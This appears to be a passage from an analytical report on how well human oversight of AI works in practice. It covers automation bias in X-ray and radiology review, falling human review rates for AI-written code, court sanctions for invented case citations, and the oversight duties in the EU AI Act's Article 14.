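Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three such measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the reviewers most in need of help.

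Answering before seeing an AI's opinion does not stop people from changing a right answer to a wrong one. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's opinion. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points. At the overall rates, the advice would help on balance unless the AI was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. The study does not show whether people would have done worse if they had seen the AI's opinion first. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial from the same year that tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. Both approaches improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors working with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

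An independent answer also takes time. The radiologists in the aneurysm study looked at the software's marks first and took 136 seconds per scan on average, compared with 179 seconds without AI. Requiring them to read each scan unaided before seeing the marks would raise the average to at least 179 seconds, about a third more. A hospital that bought the software to save time would have little reason to require this for every scan, though it might for a random sample or for low-confidence results.

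Delays and written reasons are simpler to impose, but people can satisfy both without thinking. If an organisation asks for reasons, the emissions experiment suggests it should do so whether people accept or reject an output.

Checking sources works best when the check is easy. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when verifying the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task. A reviewer can find out in a minute whether a court case exists, but has to read it to know whether it supports the argument. A rule that only requires reviewers to open each source won't make them read it.

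### Three times as many code changes

Programmers have reviewed each other's work for decades. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reads it, comments and approves it before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this process at a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

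By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment from about 39 to 21 percent. Multiplying these shares by the growth in volume gives a rough picture of where human attention went:

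| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People were doing more reviewing than before, but the amount of code that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Automated reviewers checked much of that code, and their coverage rose from about 19 to 84 percent of pull requests. The typical human reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. This suggests that reviewers read less closely, although careful readers also often approve code without comment because they find nothing to say.

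Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to fix bugs soon after merging AI-written code. This is weak evidence, as He and colleagues acknowledge. A company undoes a change only after someone notices a problem, and some defects take months to appear. Human review may also never have caught many defects, in which case losing some of it would do little harm.

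Open-source projects show a milder version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that people reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI throughout the period studied, while the rate for those that did was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Among "fleet operators", the group with the most evidence of automation, the human review rate fell from about 50 percent to below 30. In a survey of programmers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that using AI for review solves the problem of volume.

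None of these figures shows what share of faults reviewers catch, because measuring that requires planting faults. In a 2025 experiment by Rosalia Tufano and colleagues, 29 experts reviewed programs with planted faults, and some of the experts started from a review written by a language model. Those experts concentrated on the lines the review mentioned. They found more minor faults than people working alone, but they did not find a larger number of serious ones or save any time. No company appears to have published catch rates for faults planted in its programmers' everyday work.

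Results are more encouraging for planted errors in medical reports. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a study by Gertz and colleagues that used 200 radiology reports with planted mistakes, such as confusing left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89 percent of the errors, less senior doctors 80 percent and GPT-4 83 percent. GPT-4 took 3.5 seconds per report, while the fastest human took 25 seconds. But the doctors were proofreading and had good reason to expect errors. The prevalence effect would probably lower their catch rate in ordinary work.

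### Invented cases in court

Lawyers who use AI face penalties for careless reviewing. Language models sometimes invent court cases, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which even specialist legal research tools gave false information in 17 to 33 percent of answers. Filing an invented case shows that the lawyer failed to check it, and the other side can expose it with a quick search. Tesla suspends drivers for failing an attention check, whereas a judge punishes the missed error itself, so a superficial check won't satisfy the court if it misses a fake case.

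The best-known early example in Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023. Some penalties are now much larger. ComplexDiscovery reports a $30,000 fine from a federal appeals court in early 2026, and $109,700 in sanctions and costs against a lawyer in Oregon. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a case in which a court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 of the other side's fees and recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise.

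The cases have kept coming. The database listed about 712 decisions worldwide in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company. The table shows yearly counts from Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) for American lawyers, and from Law360 Canada for everyone who appeared before Canadian courts and tribunals:

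| Decisions about invented citations | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far | Full year at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, involving a lawyer | 14 | 207 | 361 by 10 October | About 470 |
| Canada, all parties | 7 | 80 | 24 by 10 March | About 130 |

It is tempting to conclude that penalties don't work. But the count depends on three things:

recorded cases = filings written with AI × share that contain an invented case × chance that someone notices and a court records it

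Penalties are supposed to reduce the share of AI-assisted filings that contain invented cases, but the number of such filings and the chance of detection have probably both risen. More lawyers use AI each year, and judges and opponents now know to look for fake cases. Charlotin offers an automated checker. If lawyers' use of AI had doubled between 2025 and 2026, the chance of detection had risen by half, and lawyers were as careless as before, the count would have tripled. It is actually running at about 2.25 times the 2025 level, so under these assumptions each AI-assisted filing would be 25 percent less likely to contain an invented case. The growth rates for AI use and detection are hypothetical, but they show that deterrence can work while the count rises.

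A judge may rule on a filing months after a lawyer wrote it, so the large penalties of early 2026 came too late to influence many of the filings behind that year's decisions. Growth has slowed, from about 15-fold among American lawyers between 2024 and 2025 to just over twofold, but either deterrence or better models could explain the slowdown.

The worldwide total is even less useful, because only 496 of the 1,598 cases recorded by 9 June 2026 involved a lawyer, according to American Legal Blogger (2026). Many of the rest involve people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose and may never have heard of the penalties. Courts are sometimes lenient with them. Charlotin records that a federal court in Florida declined to sanction one such person in January 2026, partly because he had tried to correct the error.

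The cases do show that penalties have not eliminated the problem. Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, notes that it persists despite court orders on the use of AI, formal ethics opinions and training. Researchers could measure deterrence by checking every citation in a random sample of filings from before and after a court began imposing heavy fines, then comparing the change with the change in courts that did not. They could make a similar comparison for a new state court rule, mentioned by UNC Law Library, that requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist.

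### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates systems before they fail. Article 14 covers AI that the Act classes as high-risk, which includes many systems used in hiring, education and medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Supervisors must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The system must also allow them to "remain aware" of automation bias. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

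These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, 2026), postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The later date should apply to most diagnostic software. An ordinary coding assistant, or a chatbot that helps a lawyer draft a brief, is generally not high-risk, so Article 14 won't apply.

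Article 14 does not require anyone to measure attention. It sets no minimum catch rate and does not mention planted tests, review times or gaze. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but not to test whether those people catch errors. A regulator could argue that oversight is "effective" only if there is evidence that it works, and technical standards may eventually require such evidence. Until then, a provider could plausibly meet the duty on automation bias with a warning and some training. Training may not prevent that bias, since wrong answers from ChatGPT lowered the scores of the doctors in Pakistan even after 20 hours of training.
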